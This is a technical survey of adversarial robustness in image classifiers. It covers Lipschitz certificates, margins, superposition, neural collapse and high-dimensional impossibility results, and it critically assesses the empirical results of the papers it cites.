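A global constant must hold where the scores change fastest, even if that is far from the image x. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) instead bounds how fast the scores can change near x. The proof applies to any classifier with continuously differentiable scores. Let g be the difference at x between the score of the predicted class i and that of a rival j. Along the straight line from x to x + δ, this difference shrinks by at most ‖δ‖ times the largest dual norm of its gradient. To erase the lead, a perturbation must therefore have norm at least g divided by that largest gradient norm.

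The bound on the gradient holds only within a ball of some radius R around x, so the certified radius cannot exceed R. A larger ball raises this cap but may include points where the gradient is larger. Suppose the lead is 1, and the gradient has length at most 1.5 within 0.1 of x, at most 2 within 0.5, and at most 5 within 1. The smallest ball certifies a radius of only 0.1, because 1/1.5 exceeds the cap. The middle ball certifies 1/2 = 0.5, and the largest 1/5 = 0.2. Hein and Andriushchenko searched for the best R for each input, then took the worst case over the rival classes.

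They bounded the gradient of the score difference rather than of each score separately. This helps because a change that raises both scores equally doesn't affect which is higher. For a linear classifier, the gradient is the same everywhere, so their bound reduces to the exact margin formula.

The experiments used networks with a single hidden layer of 1,024 neurons. On digits and CIFAR-10 images, the radius guaranteed by the global constant averaged between 13% and 69% of the radius guaranteed by the local one, depending on the data and the type of regularisation. The local bound was impractical to compute for deep networks, because the calculation has to treat almost every path through the network separately.

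Hein and Andriushchenko concluded that global constants would be too coarse to be useful for deep networks, but their comparison mixes two effects. Their global constant was a product, the norm of the hidden layer times ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖, so their local bound improved on it both by considering only inputs near x and by avoiding that product. In the digit network of Tsuzuku and colleagues, considering only inputs near x accounted for a factor of about 1.13. The two papers used different networks and different estimates, but together they suggest that the product was the main obstacle, and training can reduce it.

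### Only the ratio of margin to sensitivity counts

Scaling up the last layer increases the logit margin without changing the feature-space margin, but a different rescaling can increase the feature-space margin too. In a ReLU network, multiplying the weights and constants of the last hidden layer by ten and dividing the weights of the final layer by ten makes every feature vector ten times longer. The feature-space margins also become ten times larger, but the network still computes the same function, with the same scores and confidence for every image.

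The inequality still holds because L has grown by the same factor as the margin. A network with a margin of 2 and L = 10 becomes a network with a margin of 20 and L = 100, and the certified radius is 0.2 in both cases. A feature-space margin therefore gives no information about robustness without a Lipschitz constant, and a small Lipschitz constant gives none without a margin. Dividing all the logits by a thousand makes them a thousand times less sensitive to the input, but it also shrinks their margins by the same factor.

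In their survey *Recent Advances in Large Margin Learning*, Guo and Zhang (2021) point out that enlarging margins in a network's output or hidden layers does not necessarily enlarge them in the input space, because the layers in between distort distances. A training method that rewards large margins also has to stop the optimiser from increasing them through scaling alone.

### Training for a larger ratio

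One approach controls only the sensitivity. According to Guo and Zhang, Sokolić and co-authors (2017) constrained the network's Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input value. The norm of the Jacobian at x is the factor by which the network stretches very small changes to x. Sokolić and co-authors reported better test accuracy with this penalty. Hein and Andriushchenko used a related penalty, the squared length of the difference between two classes' gradients, averaged over pairs of classes and training points. On a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, it roughly doubled or tripled the size of the perturbations that their attack needed, but slightly reduced accuracy. Both penalties act only at the training points, so they don't rule out a steep slope a short distance away. The attack was also a simple one based on linearising the classifier,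 and a stronger attack might have found smaller perturbations.

Elsayed and co-workers (2018) put the ratio into the training objective. For two classes with a single score f, Guo and Zhang give it as |f(x)| divided by the dual norm of the gradient of f at x. This is the exact margin for a linear classifier and an estimate for a nonlinear one, and rescaling f doesn't change it. Taking the gradient with respect to a hidden layer's activations gives an estimate of the margin at that layer. At the last hidden layer, the estimate equals the feature-space margin because everything after that layer is linear. In the input space, the estimate can be badly wrong. If f(x) = 1 and the gradient at x has length 0.5, the estimated margin is 2, but if the gradient's length rises to 5 just beyond x, the boundary may be only a little over 0.2 away.

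Lipschitz-margin training optimises directly for a guaranteed radius c, which the user picks. At every training step, the method calculates the layer-by-layer bound L for the whole network, adds √2 · c · L to the score of every class except the true one, and computes the ordinary loss from the altered scores. To get a low loss, the true class's original score must exceed every other score by at least √2 · c · L, which is the condition for a guaranteed radius of c. Scaling up the scores does not make this condition easier to meet, because L grows by the same factor. If c is too large, the best solution is a constant function, which is perfectly robust but gives every input the same scores.

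On the digit network, this training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, more than the median distance of 0.97 at which an attack had succeeded against the ordinarily trained network. Tsuzuku and colleagues also trained a 16-layer residual network on photographs of house numbers. Under attack with an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, it was 55% accurate, compared with 21% for the same network trained with weight decay. Its accuracy on unaltered images fell from 98.3% to 96.4%. The certified radii were much smaller than 0.5, and just over half of the test images had one above 0.029. Keeping the bound tight was much harder in the deeper network.

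#### Minimum and average margins

It also matters which margins training enlarges. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, distinguished the minimum margin, which is the smallest distance from any training example to the decision boundary, from the average distance to the boundary. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish the digits 0 and 1, because both quantities have exact formulas in that case. During training, the minimum margin rose towards its largest possible value while the average distance fell, and both trends continued after the training error had reached zero. Estimated margins showed the same pattern in nonlinear networks on CIFAR-10. Wu and Yu argue that ordinary training moves the boundary away from the few hardest examples and closer to most of the others.

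The average margin predicts robust risk better than the minimum does, but not reliably. Suppose one classifier has margins of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 2 on four inputs, and another has 0.3 on each. The first has the larger average, about 0.58, but at ε = 0.2 its robust risk is 3/4, while the second classifier's is 0. Wu and Yu reduced this problem by capping each margin in their training objective, so that a few very large ones could not dominate.

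Their objective rewards capped margins in feature space and adds a penalty that pushes each weight matrix towards orthogonality. An orthogonal matrix preserves every length, so its norm is 1, and the penalty therefore keeps L close to 1. On a fully connected digit network attacked with an ℓ2 radius of 2, accuracy was 5% after ordinary training, 34% with the orthogonality penalty alone, and 38% with both terms, so most of the gain came from controlling sensitivity. The margin term is a training target and not a certificate, because it uses score differences without dividing by ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖. With weight vectors of length 1, a score difference can be up to twice the true distance.

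Their results for a convolutional digit network look unreliable. After ordinary training, the network kept 87.5% accuracy under attack at a radius of 2, even though its estimated average margin was 1.01. If 87.5% of the inputs had margins above 2, the average would be at least 1.75. Either the margin estimates were far too low or the attack missed many adversarial examples. Large scores can cause such misses by making the gradient vanish, a failure that Croce and Hein later diagnosed in other published models.

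#### Margin and consistency together

Khazem (2026), in *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models*, adds two terms to the usual loss, which aim to increase the margin and make the scores less sensitive to input changes. The first penalises a logit margin below 1. The second penalises any difference between the predicted probabilities for an image and those for a slightly noisy and blurred copy. The paper also proves the local version of the margin inequality: if the score differences change by at most L per unit of distance within r of x, then the prediction stays the same for input changes of size up to the smaller of r and (logit margin)/L.

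Khazem also checked whether rescaling caused the larger margins. On CIFAR-100, the average logit margin rose by 58%, from 2.31 to 3.64, while the overall size of the logits rose by only about 5%. The estimated sensitivity fell from 4.87 to 3.52, so the ratio of margin to sensitivity more than doubled. This is the right kind of check, but the paper reports the same two margins, to two decimal places, for two different network architectures, so at least one pair is probably attached to the wrong network.

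More importantly, the sensitivity estimate averages over ten random perturbations per image, while an attacker picks the worst direction. In high dimensions, the effect of random noise is a poor guide to the effect of a perturbation in that direction. Khazem tested the method on corruptions such as noise, blur and weather effects, but not on attacks. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a 50-layer residual network on corrupted images rose from 39.9% to 43.5%. Khazem doesn't claim certified robustness, and the paper's evidence doesn't show whether the method makes the network more resistant to adversarial perturbations.

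### How much accuracy can Lipschitz networks certify?

The most direct way to get a usable Lipschitz constant is to build it into the architecture. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews ten years of networks made from layers with controlled Lipschitz constants. If every layer has a constant of 1, the product is also 1, however deep the network is. With such layers, a margin of 2 in the eight-layer extractor above would give a certified radius of 2. Computing a certificate takes one pass through the network, since L is known in advance and only the margin depends on the image.

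In principle, this constraint need not make a classifier less accurate, at least with two classes. Any classifier's score can be replaced by the distance from x to its decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other, without changing the predictions. Moving x by some distance changes this score by at most that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. The score's absolute value equals the true margin, so the certificate is exact. Hein and Andriushchenko had argued that a good classifier has a large global constant because it is nearly flat within each class and steep between classes, but this is true only of some scores, and a less steep score can have the same boundary. The difficulty is finding layers that can represent such a score and a training procedure that learns it.

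In practice, the loss of accuracy has been large. *LipNeXt*, a 2026 paper on scaling Lipschitz networks to billions of parameters, compares its networks with earlier ones, and the table shows some of those earlier results. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 108/255, or about 0.42.

| Network | Dataset | Parameters | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified accuracy at 108/255 |
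|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL Large (2022) | CIFAR-10 | 136 million | 71.6% | 49.0% |
| SLL X-Large (2023) | CIFAR-10 | 236 million | 73.3% | 47.1% |
| SLL X-Large (2023) | CIFAR-100 | 236 million | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| LiResNet (2024) | Tiny-ImageNet | 83 million | 40.9% | 8.9% |
| BRONet (2025) | Tiny-ImageNet | 75 million | 41.2% | 12.1% |

The *LipNeXt* networks beat the earlier ones on every measure in this comparison except certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255, where AOL's 49.0% was the best. AOL's result at that radius comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images and at smaller radii. For comparison, Khazem's ordinarily trained network, helped by pretraining on a larger dataset, classified 87.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

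AOL's proven robust accuracy of 49.0% is in the same range as the unproved accuracy that some networks keep under attack at a slightly smaller radius. Wu and Yu attacked small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 radius of 0.4. One trained on adversarial examples kept 47.0% accuracy, and one trained with a different defence kept 56.4%. These results are a weak standard for comparison, because the networks were small and date from 2019. Brau and colleagues describe the gap between certified and empirical robustness as narrowing, which implies that it has not closed.

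The choice of norm matters even more. An ℓ2 certificate covers an ℓ∞ attack only if the attack's longest allowed perturbation, measured in ℓ2, is within the certified radius. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ perturbation of size ε can have an ℓ2 length of up to √3,072 · ε, or about 55ε. A certified ℓ2 radius of 108/255 therefore covers ℓ∞ perturbations of just under 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255.

A network with a certified Lipschitz bound well above 1 can also certify a useful radius if its margins are large enough. *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025) reports a certified bound of 9.8 for a digit classifier with 97.1% accuracy. This classifier needs a logit margin of 0.2 × √2 × 9.8, or about 2.8, to certify a radius of 0.2. On CIFAR-10, one of the paper's methods reduced the bound from 35.45 to 13.58, so a given margin certifies a radius 2.6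 times as large.

### Where the guarantee runs out

Some networks have no finite global L to put into the inequality. Self-attention, the central operation in transformer networks, replaces each item in a sequence with a weighted average of all the items, and the weights depend on products of the items themselves. In the simplest case, the sequence has two numbers, t and a, and the weights for the first position are proportional to exp(t·t) and exp(t·a). At t = 0 the two weights are equal and the output is a/2. A small increase in t shifts weight towards a, and the output changes at a rate of 1/2 + a²/4. This rate is 1.5 for a = 2 and about 2,500 for a = 100. Since a can be arbitrarily large, no single L works for all inputs. Pixel values are bounded, so an image classifier with such layers can still have a finite constant on real images, but it may be very large. Designers who want a small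 constant have to change or restrict the attention operation.

Even when L is finite, the inequality is one-sided, so a small certified radius does not show that an input is fragile. A successful attack would show fragility. Formal verification can show either fragility or robustness by checking mathematically whether any allowed perturbation changes the prediction, but Tsuzuku and colleagues note that the computation it requires had limited it to small networks.

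The inequality also doesn't guarantee that an image with a larger feature-space margin has a larger input-space margin, as Ngnawé and colleagues point out. Suppose that L = 10 and that two images have feature-space margins of 1 and 0.5. Their input-space margins must then be at least 0.1 and 0.05, respectively. But the actual values could be 0.2 and 0.8, which would make the first image easier to attack despite its larger feature-space margin.

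## Why can a large feature-space margin be crossed by a small input change?

The margin inequality doesn't guarantee that images with larger feature-space margins are harder to attack, but in practice they often are. Ngnawé and colleagues use the logit margin to approximate the feature-space margin, and they call a network margin-consistent if the logit margin and the input-space margin rank images in the same order.

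They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every ε, some threshold on the logit margin separates the fragile images, those with an input-space margin of at most ε, from the others without error. A single pass through the network is then enough to tell whether an image is fragile. If both margins rank the images in the same order, the largest logit margin among the fragile images works as the threshold, because every other image has a larger one. Now suppose the rankings disagree, with image A having an input-space margin of 0.02 and a logit margin of 3, and image B having an input-space margin of 0.05 and a logit margin of 2. At ε = 0.03 only A is fragile, but any threshold high enough to include A also includes B.

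### How well logit margins rank images

Ngnawé and colleagues tested 32 existing networks trained for robustness, 19 on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. Most came from RobustBench, a public collection of such models. They estimated the input-space margins of the 10,000 test images with FAB, an attack that looks for the nearest border and can overestimate the distance to it.

They compared the two rankings using Kendall's correlation, which is the share of image pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A value of 0.8 means about 90% of the pairs agree. For 30 of the networks, the correlation was between 0.68 and 0.85 (the paper's text gives the maximum as 0.86). In these 30 networks, a threshold set to catch 95% of the images that were fragile at 8/255 also wrongly flagged 12% to 33% of the other images.

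The two exceptions were CIFAR-10 networks by Ding and co-workers (2020) and Xu and co-workers (2023), with correlations of 0.28 and 0.43. At the same setting, both wrongly flagged more than 80% of the robust images. Low robustness does not explain this, because the Xu network had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, one of the highest in the study, and a CIFAR-100 network with only 19.0% had a correlation of 0.83. Both exceptions were trained with methods that directly enlarge input-space margins, which might weaken the relationship between those margins and the logits, but nobody has tested this.

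The feature vectors of these two networks still contained information about the distance to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues used 5,000 training images to train a small network to predict input-space margins from feature vectors. Using its predictions raised the correlations to 0.57 and 0.62.

Later evidence on margin consistency is indirect. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) covers 84 networks, 48 convolutional and 36 transformers. Most of the images whose predictions flipped under perturbation had small logit margins. In the convolutional networks, the average shift in the logits was almost uncorrelated with the margin (correlation −0.02). If a perturbation shifts the logits of small-margin and large-margin images by about the same amount, the small-margin predictions flip first. But the study did not measure the distance to the nearest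 adversarial example, so it doesn't replicate the 2024 result. According to *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026), Ye and co-workers (2025) have already used the logit margin to select images for adversarial training.

These rankings all compare images within one network, and margins are less reliable for comparing different networks. Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, used margins in the input space and in hidden layers to predict how well networks classify new, unaltered images. In many cases, large margins did not correlate strongly with accuracy.

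### Why a Lipschitz bound does not fix the order

A Lipschitz constant limits only the most that the feature extractor can stretch distances, and the actual stretching can vary from image to image. If the extractor stretches distances tenfold near one image and twofold near another, the first image can have the larger feature-space margin and still be easier to attack.

Ngnawé and colleagues hypothesise that consistency holds when the extractor stretches distances by the same factor around every image, at least in the directions that lead to a boundary. Approximately equal stretching would still preserve much of the order of the margins. Suppose the extractor stretches every distance by a factor between a and b, and the nearest boundary point in feature space always corresponds to a real input. Then any two images whose input-space margins differ by more than a factor of b/a are guaranteed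 to have the same order in feature space. In their experiments, the distance between the feature vectors of an image and its closest adversarial example correlated with the image's input-space and feature-space margins, as the hypothesis predicts.

None of this explains why a network stretches some directions so much in the first place. One proposed mechanism is superposition.

### Interference between overlapping directions

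Many interpretability researchers believe that networks represent concepts, which they usually call "features", as directions in a layer's activation space. If a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions, the directions cannot all be at right angles, so evidence for one concept changes the readings of others. This interference stays small on ordinary inputs because only a few concepts are active at once, but an attacker can activate combinations that rarely occur naturally. The last layer of an image classifier often represents more concepts than it has dimensions. For example, ResNet-18, a standard image network, distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512-dimensional feature vectors.

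Suppose a network has five classes and a two-dimensional feature space. The classes have unit vectors at 0°, 72°, 144°, 216° and 288°. The network multiplies each class's unit vector by the evidence for that class, then adds the results to get the feature vector. A class's score is the dot product of the feature vector with that class's unit vector.

One unit of evidence for class 3, at 144°, adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the score of class 2 and cos 144° ≈ −0.81 to the score of class 1. This shifts the margin between classes 1 and 2 by 0.31 + 0.81 ≈ 1.12, although it is evidence for neither. If the five directions were orthogonal, which would take five dimensions, the shift would be 0.

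Suppose the true class is the one with the most evidence, and an input has evidence of 1 for class 1 and 0.5 for every other class. To make the scores for classes 1 and 2 equal with the smallest ℓ2 change, an attacker changes the evidence for each class in proportion to its effect on the difference between the two scores.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Class 4 | Class 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
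| Original evidence | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Change | −0.07 | +0.07 | +0.11 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Altered evidence | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

Class 1 still has by far the most evidence, but its score is now tied with class 2's, so the network makes an error. The largest changes are to classes 3 and 5, which are not involved in the error. The perturbation is only 0.19 long. If the directions were orthogonal, the attacker would need a perturbation 0.35 long and would have to bring the evidence for classes 1 and 2 to 0.75 each, which would make the true class ambiguous too.

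The feature-space margins in the two cases are similar, 0.29 with overlapping directions and 0.35 with orthogonal ones. The Lipschitz constants differ more, at √(5/2) ≈ 1.58 for the overlapping directions and 1 for the orthogonal ones. Dividing 0.29 by 1.58 gives the 0.19 that the attacker needs. In general, with k directions of length 1 in m dimensions, the constant is at least √(k/m). This is because the squares of the layer's stretching factors (its singular values) add up to k, and at most m of them are nonzero, so the largest square is at least k/m.

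### Predicting attacks from the overlaps

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trained networks on a task like this one. The input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one whose evidence has the largest total. This rule let them recompute the correct class after each attack and count an attack as successful only if the network's answer differed from it. The networks were linear, with a narrow middle layer, and were more than 95% accurate.

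For such a network, they derived the best attack from class s to class t. If the first layer multiplies the input by a matrix E, a perturbation δ changes the score difference by (wₜ − wₛ)·Eδ, which equals δ·Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ). For a fixed ℓ2 length, this is largest when δ points along Eᵀ(wₜ − wₛ). The cosine similarity between this direction and the perturbations that PGD found was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 classes in 10 dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with about 0 for random directions.

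The formula holds for any linear network, whether or not its directions overlap, so the match shows that PGD's attacks are nearly optimal but not that overlap causes the vulnerability. Changing the amount of overlap is a better test. When the middle layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network learned orthogonal directions, and 1,000 attacks produced no adversarial examples. When Stevinson and colleagues kept the width fixed and added classes, robust accuracy fell steadily. In another experiment, they forced one class's direction to stay orthogonal to the rest, and attacks between the other classes then did not change that class's inputs.

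#### Why attacks transfer

The same formula gives one explanation of why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Rotating all the directions in a network's feature space together preserves the angles between them, so the best attack on the input stays the same. Two networks that arrange their classes at the same angles should therefore share adversarial examples, even if their weights differ.

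Stevinson and colleagues varied how much the training data determined these angles. When the inputs were independent, networks with different random starts arranged their classes differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When classes tended to be active in pairs, 33% transferred. When the classes followed a circular pattern, with neighbours often active together, the networks learned nearly identical arrangements and 98% transferred. Because the arrangement comes from the data, this may answer the question that the theorems on random weights left open. It is also consistent with the view that networks share attacks because they rely on the same fragile patterns in the input.

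#### Vision transformers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on four image datasets, with a layer of adjustable width before the final layer. If an attack changes the model's prediction from class s to class t, the overlaps imply that the score of any other class c will change in proportion to w꜀·(wₜ − wₛ). They compared these predicted changes with the changes calculated from the input gradients and the perturbation, leaving out s and t because the attack's aim determines how their scores change.

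| Dataset | Correlation, width 0.2 × number of classes | Correlation, width equal to number of classes | Clean accuracy, narrow | Clean accuracy, wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.89 | 0.16 | 58.7% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.61 | 0.34 | 66.3% | 70.2% |
| STL-10 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 67.1% | 89.0% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.52 | 0.33 | 55.5% | 58.8% |

The correlation also rose in CIFAR-10 networks without a narrow layer, from 0.14 to 0.79, as stronger weight decay reduced the effective number of dimensions in the feature vectors from 29 to 6.

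These correlations describe the form of an attack, not how easily it succeeds. Part of the trend would probably appear regardless of what made the network vulnerable. In a two-dimensional feature space, an attack that moves an image from s to t can move it in few other ways, so the other scores must change with it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, also reports that adversarial robustness stayed low and roughly flat as the layer narrowed. If overlap between the classes were the main source of the vulnerability, the wide networks should have been much more robust. These tests covered only the last layer, so overlap in earlier layers could still be responsible.

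### Is superposition the main cause?

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples and perhaps the primary one. They used a small network that tries to reconstruct 100 concepts from 20 dimensions, so an attack increases the reconstruction error rather than changing a predicted class. The network stores more concepts when each one is rarer. Across 30 networks, vulnerability increased with the number of concepts per dimension, except for a dip where the network stored concepts in pairs pointing in opposite directions. Changing the rarity also changes the test data, but they argue that this should make the networks that store more concepts look less vulnerable.

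Gorton and Lewis then tested whether adversarial training reduces superposition. It reduced the number of concepts per dimension at a given rarity, and in the pair of networks they examined in detail, average interference was about half as large in the robust one. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their remaining superposition would predict. They conjecture that some arrangements of directions are less vulnerable than others with the same total superposition.

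The experiments on real networks could test only the effect of robustness on superposition, because nobody has a way to control superposition there. They measured superposition indirectly, using a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that reconstructs a layer's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary, and it should be less accurate when the layer has more superposition. On ImageNet versions of ResNet-18, the reconstruction error was lower for networks trained to resist larger attacks. PGD attacks also increased the number of active dictionary entries at the last stage from 126 to 351. Both results fit the hypothesis, but adversarial training could make activations easier to reconstruct for other reasons.

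*Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) also used sparse autoencoders, but calculated an effective number of concepts from the share of total activation that each dictionary entry receives. Four entries with equal shares count as four concepts, but if one of them receives nearly all the activation, they count as only slightly more than one. If superposition caused vulnerability in a simple way, adversarial training should always reduce this number. It did so on complex tasks or in small networks, but on simple tasks with plenty of capacity it increased the number even as it made the network more robust.

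This result means that the number of concepts in a network is not a reliable guide to its robustness. Interference could still be a cause, because a network could add concepts while moving the ones that matter for its decisions further apart. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary. This is a weaker claim than Gorton and Lewis make, and the evidence supports it better. Small changes fool the linear classifiers that separate 3s from 7s, even though these classifiers have only two classes and no hidden layer, and therefore no crowded class directions.

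### Well-separated clusters under attack

If crowded directions were the whole problem, spreading the classes as far apart as possible should help. Ordinary training often does this by itself. In 2020, Papyan, Han and Donoho described a pattern called neural collapse, which appears when training continues long after the network has stopped making errors on its training data:

- The feature vectors of each class gather around a single point, the class mean.
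- Measured from their common centre, the class means have equal lengths and are separated by equal angles, as large as possible. With C classes, the cosine of each angle is −1/(C − 1), which gives about 96° for ten classes.
- The weight vectors of the final layer point in the same directions as the class means.
- The network assigns each training image to the class with the nearest mean.

Suppose a fully collapsed network has ten classes, and each class mean is at distance 1 from the centre. Any two means are then about 1.49 apart and the border between them lies halfway, so every training image has a feature-space margin of about 0.75, the largest possible for ten class means of equal length. Papyan and his co-authors originally suggested that this would help against adversarial attacks.

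Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, tested this suggestion on two types of convolutional network. After 400 passes through CIFAR-10, the features of the training images had collapsed into clusters. Random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 hardly disturbed these clusters, but PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 changed every correct classification to an incorrect one.

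Su and colleagues found that the attacks turned the feature vectors almost all the way to the direction of another class's mean, rather than just slightly over a border, although the vectors' lengths varied. When they chose a target class for every image, the attack succeeded every time. An altered image can thus end up deep inside the wrong region, where its logit margin may be large, so a large logit margin is weak evidence that nobody has tampered with an image. The adversarial examples in the study of margin consistency had small logit margins, as expected from the FAB attack, which looks for the nearest boundary.

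Ngnawé and colleagues point out that complete collapse would also make margin consistency impossible, because all images of a class would have the same feature vector and logit margin even if their input-space margins differed. In practice the collapse is incomplete, and they suggest that the small remaining differences contain the information about the distance to the boundary.

Adversarial training also produced clusters, but in these networks the perturbed training images gathered around the same class means as the unaltered ones, only less tightly. TRADES, another robust training method, which penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its perturbed copy, produced robust networks without any neural collapse. So neural collapse on unaltered images is neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness.

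Su and colleagues also found that the ordinary networks' early layers were much more robust to the attacks. When they assigned each adversarial example to the class with the nearest mean in an early layer, they got about 40% right on both training and test images. However, the attacks targeted the full network's output, and an attack that targeted the early layers might succeed much more often.

Researchers still disagree about how to use these findings. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) argues that classes must be tightly clustered as well as separated. Su's ordinary networks had both properties on their training images, but the attacks still succeeded. *3D-ANC* (2025), a defence for classifiers of three-dimensional shapes, still aims for the equal angles of neural collapse to gain robustness. *CÆNL* (2026) takes Su's results to mean that robustness needs a separate test, whatever the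 clusters look like. This is the safer reading, since only attacks revealed the difference between the fragile and robust networks.

Even clusters that stay intact under attack may exist only for the training data. Su and colleagues found no neural collapse on test images in ordinary networks, and adversarially trained networks were even further from it.

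## Are adversarial examples unavoidable in high dimensions?

Several theorists argue that in a space with enough dimensions, any classifier that makes a few errors must have adversarial examples, whatever its architecture or training. This claim is stronger than explanations based on stretched distances or crowded class directions, which a better network might avoid.

### How a small set can be close to almost everything

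Suppose an input is a list of 3,072 numbers, each drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The squares of the numbers average about 1, so the input's distance from the centre of the distribution is almost always close to √3,072, or about 55. But its distance from any given flat boundary through the centre is the absolute value of a single standard normal number, which is less than 2.33 in 98% of cases.

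Concentration of measure means that if a set contains half of the probability, widening it by a short distance takes in nearly all of the rest. Isoperimetry concerns the sets that grow most slowly when widened. In the plane, a disc has the shortest perimeter for its area, so it gains the least area. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) explains that for standard normal data, these sets are half-spaces, which contain everything on one side of a flat boundary. So if a set has probability p, the inputs within ε of it have a probability of at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number is below t.

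The argument for unavoidable adversarial examples has three steps:

1. The classifier is wrong on a set of inputs with noticeable probability.
2. The data distribution is isoperimetric, so every such set lies close to almost all the rest.
3. Most inputs therefore lie close to an error.

Suppose the classifier is wrong on 1% of inputs. These errors are furthest from the other inputs when they fill a half-space whose boundary lies 2.33 from the centre. Even then, half of all inputs are within 2.33 of an error, or about 4% of a typical input's length, and 99% are within 4.65. Two random inputs, by comparison, are about 78 apart. Reducing the error rate to one in a billion moves the boundary out to only 6.0, or 11% of the typical length.

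### An experiment with two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the argument on data whose shape they knew exactly. Each input was a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier had to determine which sphere the point was on. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 10 million fresh points from each sphere.

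They then ran PGD from random points on the inner sphere, projecting every step back onto the sphere so that the true class stayed the same. This attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from the starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on the inner sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues also proved that for any classifier, the average distance to the nearest error on the inner sphere is at most of the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − p)/√n, where p is the error rate there and n is the dimension. For an error rate of one in ten million and n = 500, this is about 0.23. They trained 60 networks with three architectures, and whenever the error rate was high enough to measure, the average distance was close to this limit. In this problem, then, the networks could become much more robust only by making fewer errors.

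However, a classifier with no errors is possible. One of the architectures squares its hidden activations, so its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, Σ αᵢzᵢ² = 1, where z is a rotated copy of the input. This network makes no errors if every coefficient αᵢ lies between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1, and it learned coefficients in that range when every training batch was newly sampled. When it was trained on only a million points, it still made no errors on 20 million test points, but well over half of its 500 coefficients were outside the range.

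For example, suppose half of the coefficients are 0.5 and half are 1.1, so that all of them are out of range. A random point on the inner sphere has its length spread so evenly over the coordinates that its sum is close to the average coefficient, 0.8, which is below 1, so the classifier is correct. On the outer sphere, the sum is about 0.8 × 1.69 ≈ 1.35, so the classifier is correct there too. But an attacker can move a point along the inner sphere towards the coordinates with coefficient 1.1, and after a distance of about 0.36 the sum exceeds 1.

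### What the impossibility theorems assume

Other theorems replace the spheres with more general data. A 2018 theorem by Mahloujifar and co-authors covers any distribution that concentrates strongly enough, including the uniform distribution on a cube, according to *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026). The theorem assumes that the classifier makes some errors, and an attack succeeds only if the classifier is wrong about the altered input. Dohmatob's 2019 theorem is similar. According to *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023), these proofs assume an imperfect classifier and data that concentrate, such as normal data or data that satisfy a log-Sobolev inequality, which forces similar concentration.

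Fawzi and co-authors (2018) assumed that a smooth generator turns a list of standard normal numbers into an image. If the generator stretches distances by at most a factor L, moving the list by a Euclidean distance of 2.33 changes the image by at most 2.33 · L. The relevant dimension is then the number of entries in the list, not the number of pixels. A list of only 20 numbers has a typical Euclidean norm of about 4.5, so a change of 2.33 is more than half the norm.

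Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem that covers even perfect classifiers. The inputs lie in a cube with sides of length 1, and the probability density of a class is at most U everywhere. If the classifier assigns less than half of the cube to this class, then the probability that a random member of the class is misclassified or can be given a different prediction by an ℓ2 change of at most ε is at least

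1 − U · exp(−πε²)/(2πε).

The proof takes the region that the classifier assigns to other classes and adds every point within ε of it. The original region fills at least half of the cube, so the widened region leaves out at most exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the volume. The part left out contains at most U times that fraction of the class. For example, if each of ten classes fills a tenth of the cube evenly, U is 10. At ε = 1, at least 93% of each class is then either misclassified or within distance 1 of a point assigned to another class, in any number of dimensions. A change of 1 is small in a cube with 3,072 dimensions, where two random points are about 22.6 apart.

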